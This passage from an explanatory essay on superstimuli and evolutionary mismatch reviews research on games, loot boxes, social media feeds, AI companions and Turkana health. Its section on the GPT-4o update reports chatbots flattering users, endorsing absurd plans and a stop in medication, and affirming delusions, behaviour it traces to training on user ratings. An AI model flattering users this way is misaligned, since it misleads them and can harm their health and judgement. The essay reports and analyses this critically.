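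Most older studies relied on people's own estimates of how much they played, which are often inaccurate. Vuorre and colleagues instead obtained play records from seven publishers for 38,935 adults and surveyed them up to three times over about a month. An extra hour of play a day predicted a rise of 0.03 points on a 13-point mood scale and a fall of 0.04 points on an 11-point scale of life satisfaction. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, and an average player would need to play about ten more hours a day to notice a change in mood.

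Using play records avoids errors in players' memories, but it doesn't correct for who chooses to take part. No more than 3 percent of the players each publisher invited responded, and those who dropped out were less satisfied with their lives than those who stayed. Averages can also hide serious harm to a minority. If an extra hour a day lowered life satisfaction by two points for 2 percent of players and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by 0.04, the figure that Vuorre and colleagues found.

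Hours played also mattered little in other studies that logged play. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021), in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, found a small positive link between play time and wellbeing in two games. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, followed 703 American adults across 150 Nintendo games. Hours played did not predict wellbeing over any period from an hour to a year, but the value players saw in their gaming time did.

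During the pandemic, consoles were so scarce in Japan that shops held lotteries for the right to buy one, which created something closer to an experiment. Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020-2022*, used surveys of 97,602 people. The lottery analysis for the Nintendo Switch covered only 1,773 of them, according to Osaka University's *Video gaming improves mental well-being, landmark study finds* (2024). Dolan (2024), in *A unique event in Japan gave scientists unprecedented insight*, reports that owning a Switch lowered distress by about 0.2 standard deviations and owning a PlayStation 5 lowered it by about 0.1. The benefits levelled off at around three hours of play a day.

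Because chance decided who won, the lottery result is better evidence about cause than the surveys of players. But everyone in the lotteries wanted a console, and winners may have felt better partly because they got one when others couldn't. People also had fewer other things to do during the pandemic. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that games generally harm those who play them.

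In November 2019 China limited people under 18 to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays. Zendle and colleagues examined seven billion hours of play recorded by Unity, a company whose software many games use. Before the limit, 0.77 percent of accounts in an average week were used for heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on six days. Afterwards the figure was 0.88 percent, and many other countries saw similar increases over the same months.

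Zendle and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the policy didn't work, perhaps because children borrowed adults' accounts. However, the records did not include players' ages. The Chinese company Tencent has said that minors accounted for only 6.4 percent of time spent on its games. If the share was similar in these records, ending all play by minors would have reduced total play by about 6 percent. Average weekly play per account rose by 7 percent over the same period, which could have hidden such a drop. The data therefore can't show whether children played less or whether they were better off.

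### Deaths during long sessions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, cited players who died after days without rest as evidence that a game can be "so much more engaging than mere reality". The deaths show that a few people will keep playing despite hunger and exhaustion, but among hundreds of millions of players, even a one-in-a-hundred-million event will happen several times. A death also depends on the player's health, since someone with a weak heart may die in a session that another person would survive.

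Yudkowsky suggested that companies might have little reason to make a game so engaging that players lose their jobs, because players need an income to pay for their subscriptions. He doubted that this would hold once companies competed for customers. This incentive for restraint is weaker still when a game is free and earns its money from optional purchases, because a few heavy spenders can then bring in more money than many contented players.

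### Loot boxes

A loot box is a virtual package with random contents, such as a costume or a weapon. Players can earn some by playing and buy others with real money. A paid loot box works much like a slot machine. The player makes a small payment, gets an unpredictable reward and can immediately try again. *Lifting the Lid on Loot-Boxes* (Close and Lloyd, 2021) reported that about 5 percent of buyers provide half of the revenue, and that almost a third of this group are problem gamblers.

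Brooks and Clark (2023) followed young adults who did not gamble and found that those who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling six months later. This makes it less likely that loot box spending is linked to gambling only because people with gambling problems are drawn to loot boxes, but a taste for risk could lead someone to both.

*Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) reports that 45 percent of nearly 2,500 children surveyed had spent money on loot boxes. Since 2022, the British government has held that loot boxes do not meet the legal definition of gambling, and that research has linked them to gambling harm without establishing cause. On December 4, 2026, it announced a four-point plan covering age checks, awareness of risks, clearer information and monitoring. *UK Loot Box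 Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the industry's plan is due in late January and that ministers will consider legislation if progress is too slow.

The European Commission went further in November, when it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would ban paid loot boxes for under-18s, require companies to disclose the odds and let players of any age turn loot boxes off (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on a text. It is unclear how many games would count as aimed at minors (Petrov, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, 2026). Two trade bodies called the restrictions unworkable and disproportionate (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*, 2026). In the United States, no federal or state statute expressly classed loot boxes as gambling as of March 2026 (Hoppe, *How Does US Consumer Protection Law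 Apply to Video Game Loot Boxes*, 2026).

Disclosing the odds may help people who overestimate their chances, but it leaves the variable-ratio schedule unchanged. An off switch could help players who want to stop but find it hard to refuse each new offer. A ban for minors depends on enforcement and reliable age checks. Belgium already requires companies to remove gambling-like loot boxes from their games, but Zendle and colleagues cite research showing that many have not complied.

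## Do social media feeds and AI companions work as superstimuli?

Software keeps adjusting a social media feed to what each user does, whereas a slot machine runs the same game for everyone. Tinbergen had to work out which features of a bill mattered to a gull chick before he could exaggerate them. Engineers who build a feed can skip that step, because the software detects from each user's behaviour what keeps them scrolling, whether that is insults or puppies.

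Ponce and colleagues evolved pictures to excite single neurons in much the same way. A feed is more limited because it mostly selects from existing posts, although people who post for a living tend to copy whatever did well last time. A chatbot is less limited because it writes every reply for the person who will read it.

Feeds and chatbots count as superstimuli only if they meet the criteria of strength, origin and harm. Adapting to the individual isn't enough, since a good bookseller also learns what a customer likes.

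### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that decides which items to show a user and in what order. Many such systems predict how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, multiply each probability by a weight, and add up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The weights that Twitter published that spring counted a like as 0.5, a retweet as 1 and a reply as 13.5. With invented probabilities for two posts:

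| | Friend's holiday photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a retweet | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 4% |
| Score | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The insult ranks first, even though the user is less likely to like it, because people argue with insults and those arguments count as replies. Twitter's formula also subtracted 74 times the chance that the user would ask to see fewer posts like it. If that chance were 1 in 200, the insult's score would fall to 0.21, still higher than the photo's. Users seldom make such requests, so platforms rely mostly on engagement.

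### Do people want what the ranking picks?

People choose whom to follow, so a feed may be angry simply because the accounts they follow are angry. To separate the ranking algorithm's effect from that of users' choices, Milli's team recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets in random order.

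The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Participants said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the unranked ones (by 0.06), and for political tweets they preferred the unranked ones (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline.

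The ranking increased use more than it increased what people said they valued. This is reasonable evidence that the ranked feed is a stronger stimulus, but it compares one feed with another, and nobody has compared a feed with village gossip, which might be its natural counterpart. People may also be embarrassed to admit that they enjoy political insults, in which case their answers would understate what they value.

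Milli and colleagues cite a proposal by William Brady and others that humans evolved to attend to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group, and that ranking algorithms exploit this bias. The extra anger in the ranked timeline fits the proposal, but the experiment could not show whether participants inherited the bias or learned it online.

Ranking by what people say they want has drawbacks too. When the researchers reordered each person's tweets by stated preference, anger and partisanship declined, but mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. They had only about twenty tweets per person to reorder, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

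Some popular claims about feeds have less support. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme political videos on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading viewers down "rabbit holes". During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their hostility towards political opponents did not measurably change.

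### Paying people to scroll less

Someone who spends two hours a day on social media may simply enjoy it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) looked for two signs that enjoyment was not the only reason for use. One was habit formation, in which use today increases use tomorrow, and the other was a self-control problem, in which people plan to use less and then fail to.

Researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and installed an app that recorded their phone use. For three weeks, some participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, and six weeks after the payments ended they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

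Other participants got a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect only the next day, and users usually could not override it on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 89 percent did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16 percent). On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. They were arranging in advance to block something they expected to do, as the woman with the thalamic electrode did in a far more severe case when she begged her family to keep the device from her.

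The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This figure depends on the model, and the limits themselves reduced use by only about half that amount. It covers time in web browsers as well as on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube. The study could not identify which features caused the problem, since no group used the same apps without ranked feeds or notifications.

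Participants varied widely around the average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They also point out that the experiment took place in 2020, before short videos spread to most platforms, so the estimate may be out of date.

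### Are users worse off?

The best evidence comes from experiments that pay people to deactivate their accounts. Allcott and colleagues report in a 2020 study that four weeks without Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and in a 2025 study that five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved it by about 0.05. An improvement of 0.09 would move an average person from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 54th. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut back, the effect was the same size, mostly because participants concentrated better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

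These effects are small, but an effect of 0.09 is 25 to 40 percent of what psychological interventions such as self-help and group training achieve. As with video games, a small average effect could hide serious harm to a minority. Most of the participants were adults, while the public argument is mainly about teenagers. Among teenagers, Orben and Przybylski (2019) found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing across three large surveys. Surveys of this kind cannot show whether technology use affects wellbeing or wellbeing affects technology use.

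Another weakness of deactivation experiments is that each participant leaves while their friends stay. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for a month. The average was $59 if other students kept using it. But students were willing to pay an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Many were evidently using TikTok partly because they didn't want to be left out. This harms them, but it is a coordination problem, which a product could create without being a superstimulus.

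The result also makes it harder to estimate the monetary value of social media. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while a single platform may be worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to them. The larger figures are based on how much people would have to be paid to go without the product. Someone addicted to heroin would also demand a lot to go without it, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that the product benefits its users.

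### The law on addictive design

Courts and regulators have moved faster than the research. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child. Campaigners welcomed that verdict and one in New Mexico a day earlier (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to the companies' platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and by July both companies had appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

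In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, cutting short a federal trial in Oakland. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the changes Meta promised for children, including a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts.

Meta also settled a second Los Angeles test case during jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). In early November Snap settled with two teenagers who blamed Snapchat for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). A verdict about one person is weak evidence about the average user, and a settlement is weaker still, since companies settle for many reasons.

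The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok under the act, arguing that endless new content can push users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta and called for it to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

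The European Commission issued a second finding against TikTok on November 6 over its "For You" feed, which shows users more of whatever they interact with, even material about sadness or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). TikTok rejected the finding as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the case against Meta as contestable.

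Autoplay and infinite scroll make a reward constant and effortless, as a full refrigerator does, and remove the moments at which a person might stop, but they don't exaggerate any cue. "Like" counts are a better candidate for a superstimulus because they turn social approval into a number that can run into the thousands. The Commission's complaint that teenagers can easily dismiss Instagram's time limits fits the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which limits that were hard to override worked.

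### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell chatbots designed for this, but most people who want company from an AI use a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT. In a representative sample of 2,028 British adults, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily.

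The figures come from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, who then ran an experiment on the same people. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the model's own to push its behaviour in some direction:

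steered state = original state + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained a vector that made Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, more "relationship-seeking". Its replies included jokes, emotional language, claims of past experiences and expressions of interest in the user. The researchers used the vector at five strengths (λ), from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (very warm). A separate group of raters confirmed that warmth rose steadily with λ while the replies stayed coherent.

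Each participant talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with a model that either could or could not draw on earlier conversations. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never rated the warm versions as more helpful.

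Attachment, by contrast, grew. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, and this sadness rose over the month in every group, faster with warmer models. People who had used the warm versions were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, while a single conversation had no such effect.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting separating from liking, and sorted participants by how the two had changed:

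| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Random variation in people's answers would account for some of the 23 percent who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. When warmth was combined with personal conversation, there was one extra person for every 11.

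Sadness at the end of a conversation is also a less precise measure of wanting than what someone will do to get a reward. Kirk's participants talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so the trial could not show whether anyone would use it compulsively. When given the option at the end, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but the warm versions did not lead to significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

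Warmth improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank each week, and after a month warmth had made no difference to their emotional health, loneliness or social connections. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same. This suggests that the personal group missed a benefit rather than being harmed, although people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

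Liking and attachment peaked at a warmth of about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off, much as gull chicks lose interest in rods that are too thick. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as λ = 0.28, so companies could still make their chatbots more appealing by making them warmer. Access to earlier conversations did not make the model more likeable or engaging, though memory is only one way to tailor a chatbot to an individual.

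Participants preferred the model at λ = 0.5 to the unaltered model, which shows that exaggerating social cues can increase a chatbot's appeal. No group talked to a person, so the study doesn't show whether a chatbot appeals more than a friend.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a similar trial earlier in 2025. Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, either by text or with a neutral or engaging chatbot voice, and varied what they talked about. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

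### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Chatbots can please users by agreeing with them as well as by being warm. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define sycophancy as unjustified agreement or endorsement, and trace it to how companies train chatbots. Raters compare two replies, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies like the one they preferred. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

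The best-known case of a chatbot flattering its users followed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and users posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

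A small change in the weight given to user ratings can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and a thumbs-up from 60 percent of users, while a flattering one gets 0.7 and a thumbs-up from 90 percent. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.92 to 0.88. If they have a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply does, at 1.15 to 1.10.

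Flattery could become an exaggerated cue in OpenAI's new version without anyone at the company choosing it. Some expert testers said the version felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release.

Research on AI flattery includes a direct comparison with people, which most evidence on feeds and companions lacks. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They still trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

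Agreement from a friend is useful partly because the friend might have disagreed. A model that agrees with almost everything provides agreement without the information it normally carries, so sycophancy both exaggerates a social cue and separates it from its benefit. The evidence of dependence is weaker, because saying after a short conversation that you would use a model again does not show that you would be unable to stop.

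Anderson and colleagues also describe press reports of people whose chatbots affirmed their delusions for days or weeks while they lost sleep and withdrew from their families. Some ended up in hospital or jail. These reports show that severe harm can accompany heavy use, but not how often it does or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

### Training for wellbeing

Kirk's results suggest a flaw in current training. Companies mostly collect preferences after a single exchange, when a warm model has its greatest advantage, so the ratings overstate how much people will like the model a month later.

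Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer an optional mode trained on longer-term outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards a goal. Users would choose whether the model should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. The model would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it.

The main difficulty is that users can give a thumbs-up in seconds, while regret may take months to appear and has many causes besides the chatbot. Developers would need to follow users over time and work out which of hundreds of replies had helped. Companies that earn more from heavier chatbot use also have little reason to train a model that sometimes tells users to log off.

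An optional mode works only if people choose it. The 89 percent who set limits on their own apps suggest that many would. But Allcott and colleagues had walked them through the process, and think fewer would have done so alone. Users also want different things from a chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about the loss that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days.

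## How can a mismatch explanation be tested?

Evolutionary explanations are easy to invent after the fact. For example, one might say that people missed GPT-4o because their ancestors needed loyal allies and the chatbot imitated one. If users had found its warmth creepy, one could say that their ancestors needed to detect flatterers. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized much of evolutionary biology for this in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They said that when one adaptive story failed, biologists tended to try another instead of considering a different kind of explanation.

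### What a testable claim needs

A mismatch claim can be tested if it commits itself on four points, any of which could turn out to be wrong:

1. what the ancestral environment was like, and what the trait did there
2. which cue or condition has changed
3. how that change produces the new behaviour or illness
4. what harm results, and to whom

Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, argue that researchers should also identify the population, how the trait is inherited, and how it affected fitness in the old and new environments. Few studies of people can do all of this. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* starts with a more practical requirement, that the condition be more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one. Researchers usually use small-scale subsistence societies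 as a proxy for the ancestral environment, although the people in them are also modern humans.

The mismatch explanation for mayflies laying their eggs on asphalt meets all four conditions, but many mismatch claims about people don't. Chang and Durante (2022), in *Why consumers have everything but happiness*, propose that social anxiety has increased because the human brain evolved in groups of 50 to 100 people and still treats everyone we meet as someone we must impress. The ancestral condition is plausible, and the number of people we meet has certainly changed. The proposed mechanism is weaker, since most people care much less about impressing a cashier than a sister. The timing also fits poorly. Chang and Durante point to a rise in depression and anxiety since 2005, but city dwellers had already been living among thousands of strangers for generations. Social media may have made the difference,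 but that would need its own evidence.

Researchers also seldom mention evolutionary matches, in which technology brings the environment closer to what people need, as Yong and Kanazawa (2025) observe in *Why evolutionary mismatches are ubiquitous while evolutionary matches are rare*. Central heating is a likely example. A theory that predicts harm from novelty should also explain why so many novelties are harmless or helpful.

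### Herders and their relatives in the city

Comparing hunter-gatherers with Americans is a poor test of mismatch because the two groups differ in genes as well as way of life. *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health* (Lea, Martins and colleagues, 2020) makes a better comparison, among the Turkana of northwest Kenya. The Turkana are traditionally nomadic herders who get about 62 percent of their calories from milk. In recent decades, some have given up herding but stayed in the same remote region, while others have moved to cities in central Kenya.

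The researchers interviewed and examined 1,226 Turkana adults in 44 places. They took up to ten measurements from each person, including blood pressure, blood sugar and waist size, and calculated the share that American health bodies consider unhealthy.

| Group | People who often use sugar | Average share of measurements in the unhealthy range |
|---|---|---|
| Herders | 3–4% | 4.0% |
| Rural, no longer herding | 38–47% | 6.8% |
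| Urban | 95% | 13.4% |
| US adults | – | 38.8% |

None of the herders was obese. On average, city dwellers had a BMI almost 10 percent higher than the herders', and their blood pressure, blood sugar and triglycerides (a fat in the blood) were also higher. Blood sugar and body fat were worse in the city only among women, and levels of "good" and "bad" cholesterol did not differ between the groups.

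The rural people who had given up herding used sugar about ten times as often as the herders did, yet did not differ significantly from them on any single measurement. Lea and colleagues suggest that a change in lifestyle damages health only beyond some threshold. Alternatively, the study may have missed small differences, since only about 400 people had their cholesterol tested.

The researchers investigated what made city life unhealthy by checking how much of the health gap between town and country disappeared when they accounted for other differences between people. Eating more kinds of starchy and sugary food explained part of the gap in waist size and BMI, but not the gap in blood pressure. Population density and having a job tied to the market economy usually explained more than diet did. The number of meals also mattered for three of the six measures tested. Rural people typically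 ate once a day and city dwellers two or three times, which suggests that abundance is at least part of the problem. The study did not test whether people found city food unusually attractive, so it supports mismatch but doesn't show that a superstimulus was involved.

The main weakness is that people chose where to live. Lea, Waigwa and colleagues (2021) warn in a later paper, *Socioeconomic status effects on health vary between rural and urban Turkana*, that those who move to cities are probably not typical of the Turkana. If people who were already heavier or less active were more likely to move, the city would look worse for health than it is. Researchers would need to measure the same people before and after they moved.

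*Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health* (Watowich, Arner and colleagues, 2026) also found that diet was not the best predictor of health. The researchers studied about 3,700 Turkana and 1,119 Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia, and scored each person's way of life on up to ten scales. In both groups, scales based on possessions and on infrastructure such as electricity and sewage predicted health better than the scale for shop-bought food, which the researchers had expected to do best.

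Watowich and colleagues think that infrastructure such as electric light, which doesn't itself make people fat, may indicate how long people have had access to shops and how little they need to walk. Measurement may also be part of the explanation, because the food scale used only three items (sugar, salt and cooking oil) and people report what they own more accurately than what they eat. *Physical activity and cardiometabolic health across an extreme lifestyle gradient* supports the idea about walking, at least among the Orang Asli, since those who took more steps and spent less time inactive were healthier on many measures. The energy study of 34 populations pointed to diet as the main cause of obesity, but inactivity could still harm the heart without adding much weight.

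### Which ancestors, and which environment?

The philosopher David Buller, in *Adapting Minds* (2005), and the biologist Marlene Zuk, in *Paleofantasy* (2013), object that there was no single ancestral environment. Human ancestors lived on coasts, in forests and on savannas, through large changes in climate, and they left little evidence of how they courted or competed for status. Zuk adds that they were never perfectly adapted to any of these places, so there is no ideal past to return to.

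This objection damages some claims more than others. A claim about candy requires only that no ancestral population had refined sugar in quantity, which is safe to assume, but a claim that people evolved to compare themselves with a few dozen rivals depends on facts about ancient social life that no one can check directly. The Turkana results also suggest that the precise ancestral way of life may matter less than its critics and admirers suppose. Herding is at most about 12,000 years old, yet contemporary hunter-gatherers' hearts are no healthier than those of herders.

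Buller and Zuk also point out that humans have kept evolving. Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. About a third of the world's adults still produce it because they carry genetic variants that spread among dairying peoples within the last several thousand years.

The Turkana are another example. In *Adaptations to water stress and pastoralism in the Turkana of northwest Kenya* (2025), Lea and colleagues analysed the genomes of 367 people whose ancestors had herded animals in extremely dry conditions for 5,000 to 8,000 years. They found strong recent selection near *STC1*, a gene active in the kidneys and involved in the response to dehydration. An outside geneticist told Live Science that most human adaptations involve many genes, so *STC1* is unlikely to be acting alone.

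Recent evolution changes the baseline for a mismatch but doesn't rule one out. The Turkana's relevant past includes thousands of years of desert herding as well as the Stone Age. Five thousand years is about 200 generations, whereas mass-produced snacks have been common for only a few generations and smartphones for less than one. The *STC1* finding could lead to a better test. If people with the desert variant were less healthy in cities than their neighbours without it, researchers could trace the harm to a particular inherited trait, which they could not do by comparing herders with city dwellers.

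### One word for several things

Philosophers of biology have found that researchers use "mismatch" to mean different things, and *Stranger in a strange land* argues that this makes it unclear which problems the idea can explain. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, defines it as a case in which gene variants that used to be adaptive are no longer favoured. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* bases the definition on whether a trait can still do what selection favoured it for. Other researchers count anything that harms health or wellbeing as a mismatch.

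These definitions can give different results for the same case. Diet soda counts as a mismatch if the test is whether the taste for sweetness still brings in calories, but not if the test is the drinker's health. Anyone who reports a mismatch therefore needs to say which definition they used.

People also confuse mismatches that occur over different timescales. *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (Griffiths and Bourrat, 2023) distinguishes the three kinds named in its title. In *Two Different Mismatches*, Hoogland and Ploeger (2022) describe developmental mismatch as a gap between a person's childhood and adult environments. They add that people differ in how strongly their upbringing affects them, so the same gap may make one person ill and not another.

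The Turkana study could test for developmental mismatch because many people had moved during their lives. If childhood prepares the body for the conditions around it, people born in sparsely populated places should have suffered most from city life, but they did not. Being born in a crowded place was associated with worse adult health wherever people ended up, and living in a city as an adult added to the effect. These results are evidence for an evolutionary mismatch in this population and against a developmental one.

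Morris argues in *Be fruitful and multiply* that a mismatch hypothesis can help researchers discover treatments even if it isn't the true evolutionary explanation. For example, thinking about foragers might lead a doctor to recommend walking, which would help whether or not the doctor was right about foragers. A treatment's success is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis that inspired it.

### Is "superstimulus" an outdated idea?

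In *Amusing Ourselves to Death?* (2010), Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing criticize how the social sciences use the idea of superstimuli. They argue that evolutionary psychologists still rely on Lorenz and Tinbergen's framework, most of which ethologists have abandoned. In that framework, a sign stimulus acts like a key that opens an inherited lock, the "innate releasing mechanism". This sets off a "fixed action pattern", a stereotyped movement such as a chick's peck. A superstimulus is a key that works better than the original. Later research showed that experience changes many of these responses and that the movements are less fixed than Lorenz thought.

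Newer theories, such as Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model, don't rely on a lock-and-key mechanism. De Block and Du Laing want social scientists to adopt theories of this kind and use them to reconsider the claim that such preferences come from specialized mental modules. Gull chicks peck at striped rods whichever theory explains it, so the concept of a superstimulus still describes what animals do, but it doesn't explain why they do it.

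De Block and Du Laing also doubt the standard example, overeating sugary and fatty food. They note that people may overeat it because of how the body controls appetite, not because they prefer whatever is sweeter or fatter. Feeding trials published since then partly support them, because people ate several hundred extra calories a day on diets they liked no better than the comparison diets.

Their last argument is about culture. When another species exploits an animal's bias, as a cuckoo chick does when a host bird feeds it, the animal's descendants usually become harder to fool only through selection. People can notice that something is exploiting them, warn each other and regulate it within a lifetime. The share of American adults who smoke, for example, fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 12 percent in 2022, with no relevant change in their genes. But culture also produced the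 cigarette and its advertising, and smoking kept increasing for years after researchers had linked it to lung cancer. An evolved bias may predict a new product's initial appeal better than it predicts how a society will respond to the product fifty years later.

### Measuring a taste for the supernormal

If products as different as snacks and television all exploit evolved preferences, some people might be more susceptible to the whole group. *Measuring Preference for Supernormal Over Natural Rewards* (Goodwin, Browne and Rockloff, 2015) presents a questionnaire to measure this susceptibility. It asks how much pleasure people expect from "supernormal" experiences, such as watching a favourite TV show, and from natural ones, such as seeing people smile. The answers fell into two groups, as the researchers had predicted. Goodwin's thesis, *The Psychological Mechanisms Driving Over Indulgence*,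 reports that people who gave higher supernormal ratings also consumed more of 21 products such as snack food and alcohol. Those who gave higher natural ratings consumed the same amount or less.

Goodwin, Browne and colleagues (2016), in *Rash impulsivity predicts lower anticipated pleasure response*, then gave the questionnaire to about 5,390 Australians. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated natural pleasures 3.58 on average and supernormal ones 2.96. Impulsive people leaned more towards supernormal pleasures, but impulsivity explained just 4 percent of the variation beyond what age and sex explained.

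The averages appear to contradict the idea that supernormal things are the stronger stimuli, but they aren't conclusive, because people may want a TV show more than they expect to enjoy it, and a smile is not the natural counterpart of a TV show. It is also an assumption that the products in the questionnaire are supernormal. The two groups of answers might simply separate things people buy from things they get for free. Another study in the thesis casts doubt on a single general susceptibility, because impulsivity was most strongly linked to drugs and gambling, while browsing online and social networking were more closely linked to how eagerly people pursue rewards of all kinds.

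### Do superstimuli lower birth rates?

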